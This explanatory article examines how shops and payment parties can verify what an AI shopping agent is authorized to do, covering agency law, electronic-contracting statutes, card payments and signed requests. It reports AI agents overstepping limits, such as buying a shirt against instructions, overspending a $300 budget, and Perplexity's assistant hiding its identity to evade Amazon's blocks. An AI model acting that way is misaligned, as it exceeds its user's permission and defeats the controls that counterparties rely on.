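# How to verify what an AI agent is authorized to do

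## What it means for an AI agent to be authorized

An AI agent is software, usually running on a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text, such as logging in to an account, filling a basket, changing a booking or sending a payment. People and companies now use agents to deal with others on their behalf. The user is the person or company the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, and the counterparty is the shop, service or other agent that the agent deals with. An agent is authorized to perform an act when its user has allowed that act. The counterparty was not present when the user gave permission, so it has to work out from the information it receives whether permission exists and what it covers.

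Suppose a user tells an agent to buy headphones for at most $300. The agent orders a $480 pair from an online shop and pays with the user's card. The shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the user sees the charge and objects. How to resolve the dispute depends largely on whether the shop knew of the $300 limit or could have found out about it, which these facts don't establish.

### Four questions for the counterparty

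To be sure of the order before shipping it, the shop would need to know which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, what the agent may do, and whether this purchase falls within that permission. When the buyer is software, the shop can easily know one of these things without knowing the others. That rarely happens with a human customer at a till, because the person who wants the headphones is the one buying them.

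Suppose the shop knows for certain that the order came from a well-known provider's agent. The provider may run that agent for millions of people, so the shop still has to find out which of them the agent was acting for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, says that a service must authenticate the agent software and must also authenticate the human user and capture what that user meant to delegate.

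If an agent instead signs in with the user's own password, the shop can identify the user but learns nothing about the agent, because the session looks like the user's own. As South points out, services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's, so nobody can tell from the log which of the two acted. In October 2026 CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. A bank in that position knows whose account it is but not what the customer told the agent it could do there.

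Suppose the shop now knows both the agent and the user, and that in September the user connected the agent to a shop account and approved a request to place orders. That permission is real, but much broader than the instruction about headphones that the user gave in November. A 2026 article in Stuff, a South African technology publication, discusses a similar case in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task. The headphones case is more awkward because that user did want the agent to buy something, and only the amount was wrong.

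Even a shop that knows the user's limit may have to judge whether a purchase falls within it. A $480 purchase clearly exceeds a $300 limit, but a $290 pair of headphones with $25 for delivery is harder to judge, and so is a $280 headset made for call centres. Part of the difficulty comes from how people instruct agents. A click on a form clearly records what somebody chose, whereas an agent may have to interpret free text, a photograph or a forwarded chain of emails. South names this ambiguity as a main reason why agents need new methods of authorization. Somebody has to turn the user's words into limits before any counterparty can apply them. If the agent provider's software does this, the shop is checking the purchase against the software's interpretation of those words.

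### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, has older terms for the same problem. It calls the user the "principal" and distinguishes two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the user wants it to do, based on the user's own words or conduct toward it. This is in substance the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law. An agent given a $300 limit has no actual authority to make a $480 purchase. Similarly, in an example from Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, an office assistant asked for a cup of coffee probably has no actual authority to buy a $12,000 espresso machine.

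An agent has apparent authority to bind the user when the counterparty reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief traces back to something the user said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that an agent cannot create this authority by its own conduct. An agent's assurance alone that the user had approved $480 would therefore not be enough.

Actual authority therefore depends on what passed between the user and the agent, and apparent authority on what the user conveyed to the shop. A user who set the agent a strict limit can still be bound by what they conveyed to the shop, so the headphone case has no obvious winner. These terms may not fit AI agents at all. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between one person and another, and Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, holds that a machine or computer program cannot legally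 be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. It is for the law to settle whether courts will still reason from these rules and how they would test the shop's belief. In the meantime, the two terms are useful because they distinguish the user's private instructions from what the shop had reason to think.

### Signatures, credentials and access tokens

A judge can ask what it was reasonable to believe about an agent's authority, but a shop's computer has perhaps a second to decide and needs something it can check. Most of the methods engineers offer for this use digital signatures.

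A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and the signature travels with the message. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the private key produced that signature for exactly that text. If somebody changes "$300" to "$500" on the way, the check fails.

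A valid signature shows that the text is unaltered and which key signed it, but not that the text is true. The checker needs separate evidence that the key belongs to the user or the agent provider. A thief who has copied the private key can also produce valid signatures.

A credential, as used here, is a digitally signed statement that a counterparty can check. An agent provider might sign a statement that a certain agent is working for the holder of a certain shop account. The user's phone might sign a second statement that the agent may spend up to $300 on headphones. If the provider signed that second statement instead, the shop would be relying on the provider's account of what the user wanted. A signature from the user's own device gives the shop evidence from the user, though the shop still has to trust that the user read what was on the screen.

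An access token is a short-lived credential that lets software use certain functions of a user's account. Many websites issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software access without sharing a password. When an agent shops for a user, for example, the user signs in on the shop's own page, sees the permissions the agent's software has requested, such as reading past orders or placing new ones, and approves them. The shop then issues a token to the software, which attaches it to each request, and the shop checks it. Tokens expire, often within hours, but the software can commonly get a new one without going back to the user.

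Such lists are too coarse for the headphones order. A typical entry is "place orders" rather than "place one order for headphones, up to $300". According to the article in Stuff, the user may have approved the access weeks ago, and the agent's software presents a valid token today, but the limit in today's instruction stays inside the agent provider's systems. The shop sees the valid token and makes the sale.

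An access token gives an agent access to an account. It is different from a payment token, which is a substitute card number used to pay, though an agent may well use both in one purchase.

### What each party to a card payment sees

A card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, who in the headphone case is the user; the merchant; the merchant's processor, which connects it to the card system; the network, such as Visa or Mastercard; and the issuer, the bank or company that gave the user the card. When the agent submits the order, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its processor, which sends a request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the state of the account and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment. Its answer returns to the merchant by the same path within seconds, and the merchant ships the goods if the payment was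 approved.

| Party | What it does | What it ordinarily sees of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder (the user) | Instructs the agent and later pays the bill | The $300 instruction beforehand; the merchant's name and $480 afterwards |
| Merchant | Sells and ships the headphones | The item, the price, the delivery address, the shop account if there is one, and whatever the agent discloses about itself |
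| Merchant's processor | Sends the merchant's request into the card system | The card details, the amount and the merchant's identity |
| Network | Routes the request and sets rules for the parties | The request, along with patterns across many cards and merchants |
| Card issuer | Approves or declines and bills the cardholder | The amount, the merchant, its line of business and the cardholder's past spending, but usually not the item |

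The $300 limit appears only in the cardholder's row. The agent provider also knows it, but the provider has no place of its own in the traditional chain. The merchant knows that the item is a pair of headphones, but not how much the user was willing to pay. The issuer knows the user's spending habits, but usually cannot tell whether the purchase is headphones or a television. Its approval means that the account is in order and the payment does not look like fraud. Because the issuer has never seen the limit, its approval does not confirm that the purchase is within it, though merchants may be inclined to assume so.

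### Why the question is new

Card systems could work without a record of the user's limit because a person used to be present at the purchase. According to the documentation of the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open specification begun by Google for signed records of what a user has allowed, existing payment systems rely on a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Somebody who sees $480 on a checkout page and clicks the button chooses those headphones and accepts that price in a single act. The card system then only had to check whether that person was really the cardholder, and it became good at catching stolen cards. In the headphone case, the card is not stolen and both the user and the agent are genuine, so a check for impostors would not detect a problem.

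People already make payments without being present. A subscription charges a card every month, and companies have long let employees buy things with a company card. But a subscriber agrees the terms with the merchant at the start, so the merchant knows them, and an employee is a person who can answer for a purchase. A shopping agent may choose the item, the seller and the price after the user has stopped paying attention. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, similarly says that the user may consent in advance and the agent may carry out the purchase later, but anyone handling a dispute still has to establish what the user authorized and whether the transaction stayed within it.

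Purchases by AI agents were a small but very fast-growing part of online shopping in late 2026. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, reported in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agents placed 197 times as many orders across its merchant network between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season. That growth started from a tiny base. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put agents' share of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday at less than 1%. In *美国黑五消费*, the Chinese commentary account 25号观察 (2026) gave a more exact figure, which it credited to Forter, of 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of their value. Those shares imply that agent orders were smaller than average, which is hard to reconcile with Forter's own finding that the average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, so they are best taken as a rough indication. Larger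 numbers usually measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported a 91% year-on-year rise in AI traffic to American retail sites, but this counts people who clicked a link in an AI service and then did most of the rest themselves.

How agents place their orders may matter more to a counterparty than how many they place. Forter found that in the week of November 23, 80% of agent orders went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent browsed, filled in the forms and paid as a shopper would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the shop hands its checkout to the agent directly. In early September, web pages had accounted for 15%. Between those dates Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that works through web pages and by late November was placing 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network. An ordinary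 checkout form has fields for a name, an address and a card number, but not for a spending limit.

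## When the law lets a counterparty rely on an agent

Judges developed agency law for human agents such as employees, brokers and lawyers, and its tests are clearest in cases about people. Scholars disagree about how much of it applies to software.

### The rules for human agents

American courts often follow the American Law Institute's Restatement, though it is not legislation. Under the Restatement, a human agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the user wants, so the authority covers more than the user's literal words. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) reproduces, also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the user's objectives, so somebody asked to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the user's account. A Nebraska case in the casebook shows the limits of this authority. A son who had signed medical papers for his mother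 for years also signed an arbitration agreement when she entered a nursing home. In 2009, the state's supreme court held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission, but not the arbitration agreement, which was optional.

An instruction to buy headphones for at most $300 probably lets the agent choose an ordinary delivery service. Whether the agent may spend $290 plus $25 for delivery depends on whether a reasonable person would have understood the user's limit to include delivery.

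The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, repeats the rule that apparent authority cannot rest on the agent's acts alone. But the user's conduct can be careless rather than deliberate. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined*, it is enough that a user "by want of ordinary care" lets others believe the agent has authority. Section 2.05 of the Restatement similarly makes a person liable for carelessly causing such a belief if the counterparty justifiably acted on it and suffered a loss as a result.

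Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If a user disconnects an agent in its provider's app on Monday but does not tell the shop, the user may still have to pay for what the agent orders on Tuesday.

A user can also accept an unauthorized purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, the user can do this expressly or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision, made with full knowledge of what happened. A user who reads the $480 invoice and then wears the headphones for a month has probably ratified the purchase, but a user who wears them believing they cost $290 has not. Ratification also covers the whole transaction, so the user cannot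 keep the headphones and pay only $300.

Under Section 5.03, the law treats people as knowing what their human agents know, or have reason to know, if the fact is material to the work those agents do for them. If a sales assistant reads the customer's limit in an email about the order, the law treats the shop as knowing the limit even if its owner never saw the email. There are exceptions, such as when the human agent owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

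Finally, section 6.10 protects a counterparty that relied on authority that did not exist. Anyone who claims to contract for another person impliedly promises that they have the power to do so, and must compensate the counterparty if they don't. As Ham explains, the promise holds even when the human agent honestly believed they had authority. It does not protect a counterparty that knew the agent lacked authority. The rule is of little use for AI agents as it stands, because a program has no money to pay compensation. A shop would have to persuade a court that the agent provider had made the promise, and the provider could answer that it only supplied software.

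### An agent cannot vouch for itself

English courts call apparent authority "ostensible authority," and they have argued for decades about human agents who in effect authorize themselves. In *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)*, decided by the House of Lords in 1986, the gas-trading company Mundogas employed a chartering manager, Magelssen, who had authority to sell a ship. The buyers would buy it only if Mundogas agreed to hire it back for three years, which Magelssen had no authority to agree to. A dishonest broker working with him told the buyers that Magelssen could not normally agree to such a deal but had obtained special approval for this one. They bought the ship for $5.75 million. The fraud came out in April 1982, after freight rates had fallen, when Mundogas tried to hand the ship back.

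The trial judge had found for the buyers on this point because he thought that Magelssen, though unable to approve the hire himself, had apparent authority to report that the company had approved it. Robert Goff, a judge in the Court of Appeal, pointed out that Mundogas would then, oddly, be liable if its employee claimed to have gone back and asked for authority, but not if he simply claimed to have it. The House of Lords agreed with Goff. The buyers needed a representation from Mundogas's responsible management, and nothing Magelssen said could supply one. This was so even though confirmation would have been hard to get in the time available.

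Seven years later the Court of Appeal seemed to accept much of what the Lords had rejected. The issue in *First Energy (U.K.) Ltd. v. Hungarian International Bank Ltd*, as reported in the Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, was whether a bank's manager had apparent authority to tell a customer that the bank had approved an offer of finance, when the customer knew that the manager could not approve it himself. The court held the bank to the offer, because a bank that puts a senior manager in charge of a regional office leads its customers to expect that he will tell them what head office has decided. Leow uses "the First Energy problem" to refer to the question of whether an agent can have authority to communicate approval without having authority to approve.

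Later judges have mostly reconciled the two decisions by looking at what the employer did. IndiaCorpLaw (2012), a legal commentary site, reads *Kelly v Fraser*, a 2012 decision of the Privy Council, as confirming that somebody may have authority to communicate an acceptance without having authority to agree. In *East Asia v PT Satria* (2019), the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries and territories, accepted that an employer may hold somebody out as the person who passes on approvals. But the buyer in that case had read the company's rules and knew that only the full board could sell the company's main asset, so trusting a director's assurance was not enough.

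A shopping agent that tells the shop "my user has approved $480" is in Magelssen's position. The shop would have a better case, closer to *First Energy*, if the user had agreed when connecting the shop account that the shop could treat the agent provider's confirmations as the user's own. So it can matter a good deal who signed a credential. If only the agent provider signed it, the shop still needs something from the user that made the provider a messenger. This is an inference from the cases on human agents, and no rule about credentials yet establishes it.

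A shop has even less to rely on when it deals with an impostor. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes a sale of aircraft engines in which a fraudster diverted the buyer's payment. The buyer could not hold the seller to what the fraudster had agreed, because apparent authority requires a representation from the seller itself.

### When a counterparty has to ask questions

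Even if the user led the shop to believe in the agent's authority, the shop loses the protection of apparent authority if it knew of the limit on that authority. English law also withholds this protection from a counterparty that was "on inquiry", meaning that it had reason to doubt the agent's authority and did not ask the questions a reasonable person would have asked.

A counterparty can generally rely on an agent's apparent authority without checking it every time. *Tacking fraud* (Bergson, 2026) traces this rule through a series of English cases. According to Bergson, one side in the Court of Appeal's *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025) apparently argued that nobody could rely on apparent authority without first making reasonable inquiries. Lord Justice Nugee rejected this, holding that a counterparty needs to inquire only when there is reason to believe the agent lacks authority. The Herbert Smith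 Freehills Kramer account of the case describes a foreign exchange broker suing a payment company over contracts the company had failed to honour. The court found the company liable for deceitful statements by an agent who had apparent authority. Lord Sumption had said in a 2023 Hong Kong judgment that there is "no general obligation spontaneously to inquire into an agent's authority".

A dispute over Ukrainian government bonds shows how far the law can protect a counterparty that relies on an agent. Ukraine argued that its finance minister had issued the bonds in breach of a limit in the country's budget law, and that the bondholders' trustee should have known. According to Bergson, the UK Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable trustee would have made inquiries that revealed the limit. It decided that nothing had given the trustee reason to inquire, even though the limit was in published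 legislation.

Doubts usually arise from something odd about the transaction. In *East Asia*, the directors were selling the company's only asset in a deal that would also secure more than $500,000 said to be owed to them personally. The Privy Council also discussed a 1924 case in which a company director paid the company's cheques into his own bank account, which should have caught the bank's attention. Buying a single pair of headphones for $480 isn't odd in this way, but buying forty pairs for delivery to an address the user had never used before might be.

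American law reaches a similar result because apparent authority requires the third party to "reasonably" believe that the agent has authority. Some American courts are stricter and require anyone who deals with a known agent to use reasonable diligence to find out how far the agent's authority goes. A shop that can see that its customer is an AI agent may therefore have less room to assume the agent is authorized in some American states than in England.

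### Whether a program can be an agent at all

One objection to applying any of this to software, raised by Kleinberger, is that a program cannot legally be an agent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a Restatement comment to the same effect, which describes programs as at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes, and that the drafters cited only one article in support.

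Kolt's survey shows that scholars disagree about whether to apply agency law to AI agents by analogy. Supporters point out that the law already assumes an agent with intelligence and discretion, who may carry out a task in a way the user did not expect or even contrary to instructions. An AI agent that buys the wrong headphones fits that description. Opponents reply that an agency relationship requires two people to consent to it, and that the doctrine needlessly complicates cases about software. They would treat whatever the program does as the user's own act.

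Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, borrow from agency law but warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent. In their example, a human agent allowed to spend $100 on sending a document spends $150. If the overspending falls outside the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the extra $50. By that reasoning, a human shopper who bought the $480 headphones would owe the user $180. The prospect of paying keeps human agents careful, but a program has no equivalent incentive.

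If a court applies agency law by analogy, the $300 limit defines the agent's actual authority, and the shop can charge the user only if it can show apparent authority or ratification. An innocent shop that can show neither has a claim only against an agent with no assets. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who makes essentially the same objection. Chesterman argues that agency law stops being useful when an AI system acts beyond its user's control, because the law then releases the user and presumes that the system itself can bear responsibility.

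If the court instead treats every output as the user's own act, the shop has a contract by default, and the limit matters only if some other rule releases the user from it. That makes selling to agents much safer, but it gives sellers little reason to look for limits and puts the risk of a faulty agent on users, who may know less about the software than anyone else involved.

The two approaches often produce the same result. A user who connects an agent to a shop account has usually done enough to create apparent authority for ordinary purchases. A court that treats the order as the user's own can still refuse to let a shop exploit a mistake it knew about. The approaches differ most clearly when the user conveyed nothing to the shop and the agent exceeded its instructions. Kolt suggests reconciling them by applying agency law more readily as systems become more autonomous. This may well be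 fair, but it would require a shop to know how autonomous its customer's software is.

### What the statutes on electronic agents settle

A generation ago, legislators dealt with a more basic doubt about whether computers could make contracts at all. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14, which Trellis publishes as enacted in Ohio, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise bars courts from denying legal effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it.

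So the user cannot get out of the $480 order just because no human clicked "buy". But neither statute settles whether the order binds this user. E-SIGN applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which depends on other law. Under UETA's section on attribution, the test is whether the record was the act of the person, which is the point in dispute when an AI agent is involved.

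Section 10 of UETA deals with mistakes, but it fits the headphone case badly. The whole section concerns changes and errors in transmission between the parties, whereas the agent deliberately ordered the $480 headphones and transmitted the order perfectly. One rule covers errors that individuals make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. Somebody who types 100 instead of 10 on an automated website can undo the order if the site offered no chance to correct the error. The buyer must give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. In the headphone case, the user's own agent made the error, and no individual dealt with the shop. Another rule helps a party who followed an agreed security procedure when the other side skipped it and so missed an error. A user could try to invoke that rule against a shop that had agreed to check spending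 limits, but it too applies only to changes and errors in transmission.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) addresses these cases more directly, though it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to decide differently. The accompanying guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. In the headphone case, most of these point to the user, though control may point partly to the agent provider. The guide also separates attribution from liability, and Article 7 is not meant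 to displace agency law.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the user a way to disown the action. The shop cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The first condition could be hard for users to meet, because the guide treats information about how the system works as relevant. If the agent provider had clearly warned that its agent sometimes ignores budgets, the user would find it harder to call the $480 order unexpected. The drafters also had in mind outcomes so far from what a party wanted that it would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms, so a purchase at $305 might not qualify.

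The parties can agree on different rules in advance, and businesses that trade through software may prefer to. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not adopted the draft as of the May 2026 version.

### Two cases about software that went wrong

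The leading case on mistaken software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight at the exchange cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's program then fell back on its programmer's preset emergency price of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Other traders' accounts bought automatically at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

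Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. Since no human at B2C2 was watching, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had not known that anyone would trade under a mistake, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

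The majority's reasoning does not fit a language model well, because nobody specifies in advance how the model will respond to each situation. The trial judge had expressly left aside artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own. The case may matter more for the shop's side, because the checkout is often a conventional program. A court that followed the majority would ask what the shop's developers knew when they built it. If they knew that orders arrived with spending limits attached and wrote a checkout that discarded those limits, the shop would be in a worse position than if they had never heard of such limits.

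In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page explaining it. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Riedl and Desai mention the incident as an example of what they call the errant tool problem, in which software goes beyond what its user wanted.

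*Moffatt* supports treating software as part of the business that uses it, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. The case also concerned a company's false statement to a consumer on the company's own website, so it does not establish that a consumer is likewise liable for an agent that another company designed and runs.

### The $480 headphones in three versions

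Suppose the user had connected the agent to a shop account and approved its request to place orders. Whether the law lets the shop rely on the agent then depends mostly on what the shop could see of the $300 limit.

| What the shop could see | Agency law by analogy | Order treated as the user's own | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the limit | The purchase probably binds the user | The purchase binds the user | Settled for human agents; argument for AI agents, but both approaches agree |
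| The limit itself | The shop cannot charge the user without ratification | The user can probably disown the order as a known mistake | Settled for human agents; argument where only software received the limit |
| A way to check, which it did not use | The purchase probably binds the user unless something looked wrong | Depends on what the shop should have known | Settled in England for human agents; argument for automated checks |

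When the shop had no sign of the limit, it can point to the user's approval of the agent's access, and $480 is an ordinary price for headphones. A private instruction does not defeat a belief that the user helped to create. This argument is harder to make if the agent simply filled in the ordinary checkout page with the user's details, because the shop then thought it was dealing with the user and had no belief about an agent's authority. Section 2.06 of the Restatement deals with the reverse situation, in which the counterparty does not know that its customer is acting for somebody else. Under that section, the hidden user cannot rely on secret instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the counterparty would reasonably have expected. It would be strange if the user could rely on such instructions just because the agent was hidden instead.

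Without the connected account, the shop might have only a card number and the agent's assurance. The two approaches really differ in this case. By analogy with agency law, the shop would also need some other careless or deliberate act by the user, but it would need nothing more if the order counts as the user's own.

If somebody at the shop read the $300 limit before accepting the order, the shop has little basis for holding the user to it. Lord Keith held in *Armagas* that general apparent authority can never arise when the counterparty knows of the limit that excludes the transaction. The result is much the same if the order is treated as the user's own, either under Article 8, where a country has enacted it, or under the ordinary rule against taking advantage of a known mistake.

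More often, the limit would reach a computer and nobody would read it. Under section 15 of UETA, a business receives an electronic record when it enters a system the business uses for records of that kind, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. A shop whose checkout accepts signed spending limits would therefore struggle to deny receiving one. Whether receiving the limit counts as knowing it is not settled by the statute. There is a good argument that it should, since a shop that lets software accept its orders ought to be responsible for the information that software receives. *Quoine* supports the opposite view, at least if the programmer had no reason to expect such information.

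The English cases favour a shop that could have checked but did not, as long as nothing about the order called for inquiry. But "could have checked" covers different situations. Lord Sumption, in a case about banks that Bergson discusses, took into account what a party would know if it had "a reasonable appreciation of the meaning of the information in his hands". A credential attached to the order, which the shop's system stored but never opened, is arguably already in the shop's hands, while a limit held by the agent provider is not, even if the shop could have requested it. A message telling the shop that limits apply and where to find them falls between the two. It gives the shop a specific reason to ask, so ignoring it would be risky.

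### Whether cheap checks change what is reasonable

Checking a human agent's authority can mean phoning a head office and waiting for an answer, while a computer may check a signed limit in a fraction of a second. Courts have not clearly held that a reasonable shop should check more when checking is this easy, though that conclusion seems natural.

One argument for a higher standard rests on why the law protects counterparties. In a passage that the Privy Council quoted in *East Asia*, Lord Simonds described those entitled to assume that authority exists "just because they cannot know". A shop that can check an agent's authority at almost no cost has a weaker claim to that protection. There is also economic support for a higher standard. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2001) applies the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, and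 considers a counterparty's care in checking authority as one of the factors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known American negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court did not let the industry's habits set the standard of care when a cheap and useful device was available.

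That case concerned a duty to take care of other people's property, whereas apparent authority normally creates no duty to investigate. The Ukrainian bond trustee did not have to look up the budget law, even though it was published. In *Moffatt* the correct policy was one click away, and the tribunal still found that the customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. In *Armagas* the difficulty of checking did not excuse a buyer who knew that authority was lacking, so perhaps a buyer with no reason for doubt should not be penalized because checking was easy. The user may also have been able to take the easiest precaution, such as using a card that declines anything above $300.

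The argument for a higher standard is likely to get stronger as checks become common, because reasonableness depends on what similar businesses do. If most shops read spending limits automatically, a shop that has switched the check off will look careless. It is too early to say that most shops do this. Forter found that most agent orders in late November still went through ordinary web pages, which have no field for a limit, so a shop can't be faulted for not checking one. For now, a seller that receives no limit and sees nothing unusual has the stronger argument that it was reasonable to rely on the agent, but a seller that chooses not to read limits it could easily receive is taking a risk of uncertain size.

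### A limit that only the payment processor saw

A merchant's payment processor may receive information that never reaches the merchant. Suppose the agent attaches the $300 limit to the payment data, the processor's system stores it, and the merchant sees only an approved payment of $480. Whether the law treats the merchant as knowing about the limit depends largely on section 5.03, which treats people as knowing what their agents know.

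The user would first have to show that the processor was the shop's agent. A processor that accepts money on a merchant's behalf may be its agent for that purpose, but it may also be an independent contractor, and their contract may contain terms on its status. The card network and the card issuer are less likely to be the shop's agents, since they do not ordinarily act for the merchant. The limit would also have to be material to the processor's work for the shop. It plainly is if the shop hired the processor to check limits, but if the processor's job was only to pass on card details and amounts, the shop could reply that the limit was irrelevant to that job. A duty to keep the user's payment data confidential might defeat the user's argument altogether.

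A user whose argument under section 5.03 fails could still argue that the shop should have asked its processor for the limit. But that argument again faces the English requirement that the shop have some reason for doubt, and a routine payment approval gives it none. This result is uncomfortable because a shop could avoid knowing the limit by arranging for someone else to receive that information. A court might refuse to let a shop benefit from an arrangement made for that purpose, but the question is open for shops that simply bought a standard payment service. Card rules and payment statutes may also shift the loss after a disputed purchase, regardless of how agency law treats the contract.

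## Establishing which agent is calling and whether to admit it

A shop cannot judge whether a user allowed an order until it knows that an agent placed it and which agent that was. It may then decide not to deal with the agent at all. Engineers have mostly solved identification for agents willing to identify themselves. By December 2026, American courts had only partly answered whether a site can legally turn away an agent that its own customer has chosen.

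### Why a name in a request header proves nothing

A web request is a message from one computer to another. It contains the address of the page or function the sender wants, and headers, which are labelled lines of extra information. One header, User-Agent, names the software that sent the request. But the sender fills in this header, and nothing in the web's basic design checks whether it is true. A fraudster can give a script the name of a well-known shopping agent, and a shopping agent can use the name of an ordinary browser.

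If sites block agents that identify themselves, agents have good reason to pass as browsers. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, Perplexity got around Amazon's attempts to block the assistant by not identifying it in the User-Agent line. The article points out that browsers, privacy tools and testing software do the same every day, so a generic User-Agent line is poor evidence of bad intent.

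Some sites also check whether a request came from a network address that the agent's provider says it uses. This works reasonably well when the agent runs in the provider's data centre. But Comet's assistant runs on the user's computer, so its requests come from the same home connection as the user's browsing.

### How a signed request works

Digital signatures are a better test, because only somebody with the agent's private key can produce a valid one. But companies that carry a request across the internet routinely add or change headers, which would invalidate a signature over the whole message. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024 as RFC 9421, lets the sender choose which parts to sign. The sender's software writes those parts out in a fixed format, one to a line, and adds a last line listing them and details such as the time of signing.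 It then signs this text, which the standard calls the signature base.

The merchant's software rebuilds the signature base from the request it receives, because the base is not sent with the request. It then checks the signature against the rebuilt text, so the check fails if any signed part has changed.

RFC 9421 leaves open which parts of a message to sign and where to find the public key. Web Bot Auth, a set of draft standards, specifies both for bots and agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, applies the same approach to shopping agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the merchant's main task as rebuilding the signature base and then checking the signature with the agent's public key.

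Suppose an agent opens the headphone checkout page at shop.example at 2 p.m. The values below are invented, but a shopping agent would typically sign items like these.

| Signed item | Value | What the item is for |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's domain | shop.example | Stops anyone reusing the request at another shop |
| The page | /checkout/headphones | Stops anyone reusing it for another page |
| Signing and expiry times | 14:00:00 and 14:05:00 | Stops anyone using an old request |
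| One-time value | A long random string | Stops anyone using the request twice |
| Key identifier | A short code | Shows the shop which public key to use |
| Purpose | Paying | Stops anyone passing off a browsing request as a payment |

When the request arrives at 14:00:02, the shop's software reads the list of signed items and confirms that the request is for payment, that it has not expired, and that the shop has not recently seen its one-time value. The software then looks for the public key. Under Web Bot Auth, the request also carries the address of a website where the provider publishes its keys in a standard location. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, the shop looks among the keys of agents that Visa has approved. The software then rebuilds the signature base and uses the key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the shop stores the one-time value and can conclude that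 somebody holding that agent's private key made this request, for this page of this shop, within the last few minutes.

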